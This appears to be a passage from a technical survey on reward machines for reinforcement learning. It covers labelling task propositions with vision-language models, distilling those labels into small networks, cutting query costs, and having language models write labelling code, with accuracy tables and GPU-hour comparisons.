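One round of labelling can serve every task that uses the same propositions. The 30 GPU-hours of labelling in GeoGrid covered four tasks, and a fifth task with the same propositions would need no further queries. A new proposition would take about six GPU-hours. A VLM that judges whole tasks, by contrast, has to process the recordings again for each new task. The 20 main policy runs in GeoGrid took about 50 GPU-hours, more than the labelling.

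In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li and colleagues tested how widely one set of labels can be reused across tasks. They trained a labelling network on recordings with true labels, then gave the agent new reward machines and let it compute its own rewards from the network's output. In one environment, DrawerWorld, a simulated robot works with two drawers and three boxes. The agent learned to pick up all three boxes in a given order, although no recording showed the robot handling more than one. It also held up the red box for about 1,538 steps per episode, compared with 736 in the best recording. A network trained to predict whole-task rewards from the same recordings did not help the agent on any DrawerWorld task, although it had trained on exactly those tasks.

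Even with reusable labels, the DrawerWorld agent failed at every task unless it also received rewards for progress towards each proposition, which a second set of networks estimated from the recordings. A VLM could replace the hand-written function that supplied the true labels.

Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, reuse both a network and the guarantee on its error across specifications. The network estimates safety margins, such as how far a car is beyond the minimum distance from a pedestrian, for a fixed list of conditions over time. The margin of "A and B" is the smaller of the two margins, and that of "A or B" is the larger. If no estimate on the list is too high by more than q, no combination of them is either. A single conformal calibration of the list therefore covers every formula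 that combines its conditions with "and" and "or". Training the network requires episodes with known distances and speeds, which a VLM's yes-no answers do not provide.

### Training a small network on the labels

Online training produces images that are not in any labelled dataset. Parac and Ardon therefore use distillation, training a small convolutional network to reproduce the VLM's labels and using that network from then on. In GeoGrid, the network labels all five propositions from an 84 × 84 pixel image. It does not always repeat the VLM's mistakes.

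| Environment | Proposition | VLM: accuracy | Precision | Recall | Small network: accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoGrid | All five | 99.6% | 94.5% | 98.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Manipulation | Window is unlocked | 97.0% | 98.4% | 96.2% | 98.3% | 99.1% | 97.7% |
| | Drawer is open | 74.6% | 56.3% | 90.1% | 81.7% | 64.2% | 96.5% |
| | Window is fully open | 59.0% | 42.8% | 40.3% | 58.3% | 41.4% | 37.6% |
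| Pickup | All five | 100.0% | 99.0% | 97.0% | 100.0% | 99.1% | 98.8% |

A network trained on imperfect labels tends to learn the most common label for each kind of image. In GeoGrid, each of the 640 possible images occurs an average of about 73 times in the recordings, in different episodes, so the VLM's labels for it can vary. If the VLM mislabels an image 5% of the time, the network learns the right answer, but if it mislabels the image 70% of the time, the network learns the wrong answer and gives it every time.

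The window errors seem to be mostly of this second type. They follow something visible in the image, perhaps the position of the handle, so the network can learn them. More labels from the same VLM would only reinforce them. The drawer is an intermediate case. Its false-positive rate fell from 33% to 25% and the share of open drawers missed from 10% to 4%, so some of the VLM's errors must have been scattered.

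The errors that remain after distillation are also more consistent. A VLM may give different answers for two nearly identical frames, but the small network will usually repeat its mistake while the view stays the same. This is a problem for a belief tracker that assumes independent errors. The tracker also needs the small network's error rates instead of the VLM's. Parac and Ardon measured the network's rates for the pickup detector.

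A small network can also fail on scenes unlike those in the recordings, as the gear classifier did when the camera moved. One could check for this during training by sending 1,000 of the policy's new frames to the VLM, which would take about 40 GPU-minutes for five propositions. Frames on which the two models disagree would show where the network needs new examples, but the check would miss errors that both models make.

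#### The online experiment

Parac and Ardon used the distilled network to train policies from scratch in GeoGrid. They compared these policies with ones from Ground-Compose-Reinforce, whose network had learned from true labels on the same recordings. In the first comparison, both methods gave rewards only for moves between machine states. In the second, both also rewarded progress towards the next move, which Parac and Ardon's method estimated with the VLM and Ground-Compose-Reinforce learned from the true labels. In each comparison, the two methods had the same final success on all four tasks.

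Replacing the true labels with a VLM's therefore did not reduce performance in GeoGrid. This is unsurprising, because the distilled network labelled almost every frame correctly, so the two methods used nearly the same labels. Labelling the dataset and training 20 policies takes about 90 GPU-hours, compared with 128,000 for querying the VLM at every step.

### Asking only what matters now

As in the drawer task, the current machine state can narrow the list of questions. In GeoGrid's safety task (red, then blue, then green, but no triangles), only "red" and "triangle" matter before the first visit, so two questions replace five. If the task is to reach a red triangle, one question is usually enough, because a "no" to "red" makes the answer about triangles irrelevant. The agent is on a red object in only 5.5% of recorded frames, so this averages about 1.06 questions per step. Even so, 10 million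 steps would take around 1,350 GPU-hours, so the method suits a robot in operation better than a long training run. The method appears to be untested.

Skipping questions also loses evidence. RM-VLM's tracker uses the rule that every object in GeoGrid has both a colour and a shape, so "red" detected without a shape is probably a false alarm. The table uses the earlier "reach a red object" example, with the same priors and error rates.

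| Questions asked | Answers | Belief that the task is complete |
|---|---|---|
| "Red" only | Yes | 37% |
| All five | Yes to "red" only | 6% |
| All five | Yes to "red" and "circle" | 84% |

With only one question, the tracker cannot distinguish the last two cases. A compromise is to check for "red" at every step and use the other four questions only after a "yes". At the rates in the recordings, this takes about 1.2 questions per step and still collects all five answers when they are needed. If several machine states are likely, the tracker also has to check the propositions relevant to each of them.

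#### Asking before and after actions

Planning systems save more queries by questioning the model only when an action starts or ends. If opening a drawer takes five seconds at ten steps per second, the system needs two rounds of questions instead of 50. *PLanAR* (2026) checks the scene against an action's expected effects and makes a new plan if they don't match.

Checking only after an action saves queries but delays the detection of failures that happen during it. *ConditionNET* (2025) gives the example of a robot reaching for a bottle that someone takes away. A system that checks only afterwards doesn't detect the failure until the robot has finished the movement. ConditionNET trains a network that classifies images while the robot moves, so that the robot can stop early.

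Querying the VLM less often also leaves fewer chances to correct an error, such as the misjudged preconditions that left the planner stuck in tests by Merler and colleagues. Repeating the query after a fixed number of steps, even when nothing seems to have changed, would limit how long such an error lasts. A ban such as "never open the window" must be checked throughout every action, so a small network suits it better than a VLM.

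### Detectors written as code

A language model can also write a program that does the labelling. The expensive model then runs a few times per task, and the program runs at every step for almost nothing. Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *ARM-FM*, generate the reward machine and its labelling functions together:

1. GPT-4o receives a description of the task and an image, and writes a reward machine.
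2. A second model criticises it, and the first revises it over several rounds. A person can take over the critic's role.
3. The first model writes a short Python function for each event in the machine, and the critic reviews these too.
4. The model describes each machine state in words, and the policy receives a numerical encoding of the current description.

The task DoorKey, for example, requires an agent to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The function for "has key" checks whether the variable for the carried object contains a key. Another function searches the grid for a door whose "open" flag is set. These functions read the simulator's internal state instead of images, and the prompt lists the variables they may use. Their answers are exact if the code is right, but a real drawer has no "open" flag unless someone fits a sensor.

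Agents using these machines solved three difficult grid-world tasks. The alternatives, which included an agent with a curiosity bonus and a language model that chose actions itself, made no progress on them. In a Minecraft-like world, an agent learned to collect wood, stone, iron and finally a diamond. In most of the robotics tasks, agents succeeded more often than those rewarded only for completing the task. Unlike RM-VLM's agents, these agents also received the environment's true reward, so they were still rewarded for reaching the correct goal even if a faulty function slowed learning or distracted them.

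People had to intervene in some environments. One generated machine did not allow for the agent dropping its key. Another offered too few intermediate rewards, and the robotics machines led agents to grasp an object and then leave it where it was. The published code also contains a function that defines entering the goal room as standing in the five leftmost columns, which is right only for certain layouts. The machine for the Minecraft-like world assigns the rewards for stone, iron and diamond to a transition that only wood can trigger, so, read literally, it rewards only wood. The training program may have handled it differently, since the agent learned the whole sequence, but Creus Castanyer and colleagues report no human correction of this machine.

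#### Code that reads pixels

In *Code as Reward*, Venuto, Islam and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write programs that work on images and do not need the simulator's state. From one image of the start and one of the goal, GPT-4 divided the task into steps and wrote a check for each step. In the grid world, its program recognises the key as a yellow shape with more than four corners and counts it as collected when it disappears from the image. It counts the door as open when the door's outline changes from a square to a narrower rectangle.

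An automatic test then runs each program on two expert episodes and 100 random ones. The program must register every step as complete in both expert episodes and in fewer than a set percentage of the random ones. Otherwise, GPT-4 tries again. Most programs passed after zero to six failed attempts, but the one for recognising an M-shaped block passed after 11. Agents trained with the resulting rewards solved an 8 × 8 version of DoorKey, while agents trained with only the original reward did not. For three robot tasks, Venuto and colleagues didn't train policies but checked whether the programs gave higher rewards to better policies. The programs clearly separated experts from beginners, but on two tasks they barely separated experts from a policy that acted randomly 30% of the time.

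The test is a sensible filter, but passing it is only weak evidence that a check is reliable. A check that works half the time still has a 25% chance of passing both expert episodes, and one with no false positives in 100 random episodes could still have a false-positive rate of up to about 3%. A trained policy also reaches situations that random behaviour rarely produces. For instance, if the gripper moved in front of the key, the key would disappear from the image and the check would count it as collected.

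Shadows, overlapping objects and similar colours also caused errors, and Venuto and colleagues kept the colours and shapes in the robot tasks constant to simplify recognition. These programs are therefore close to the hand-written detectors that VLMs were meant to replace. They take much less work to write, and a person can read the rule for "the door is open" before a robot relies on it. However, each program still depends on the camera and scene it was written for.
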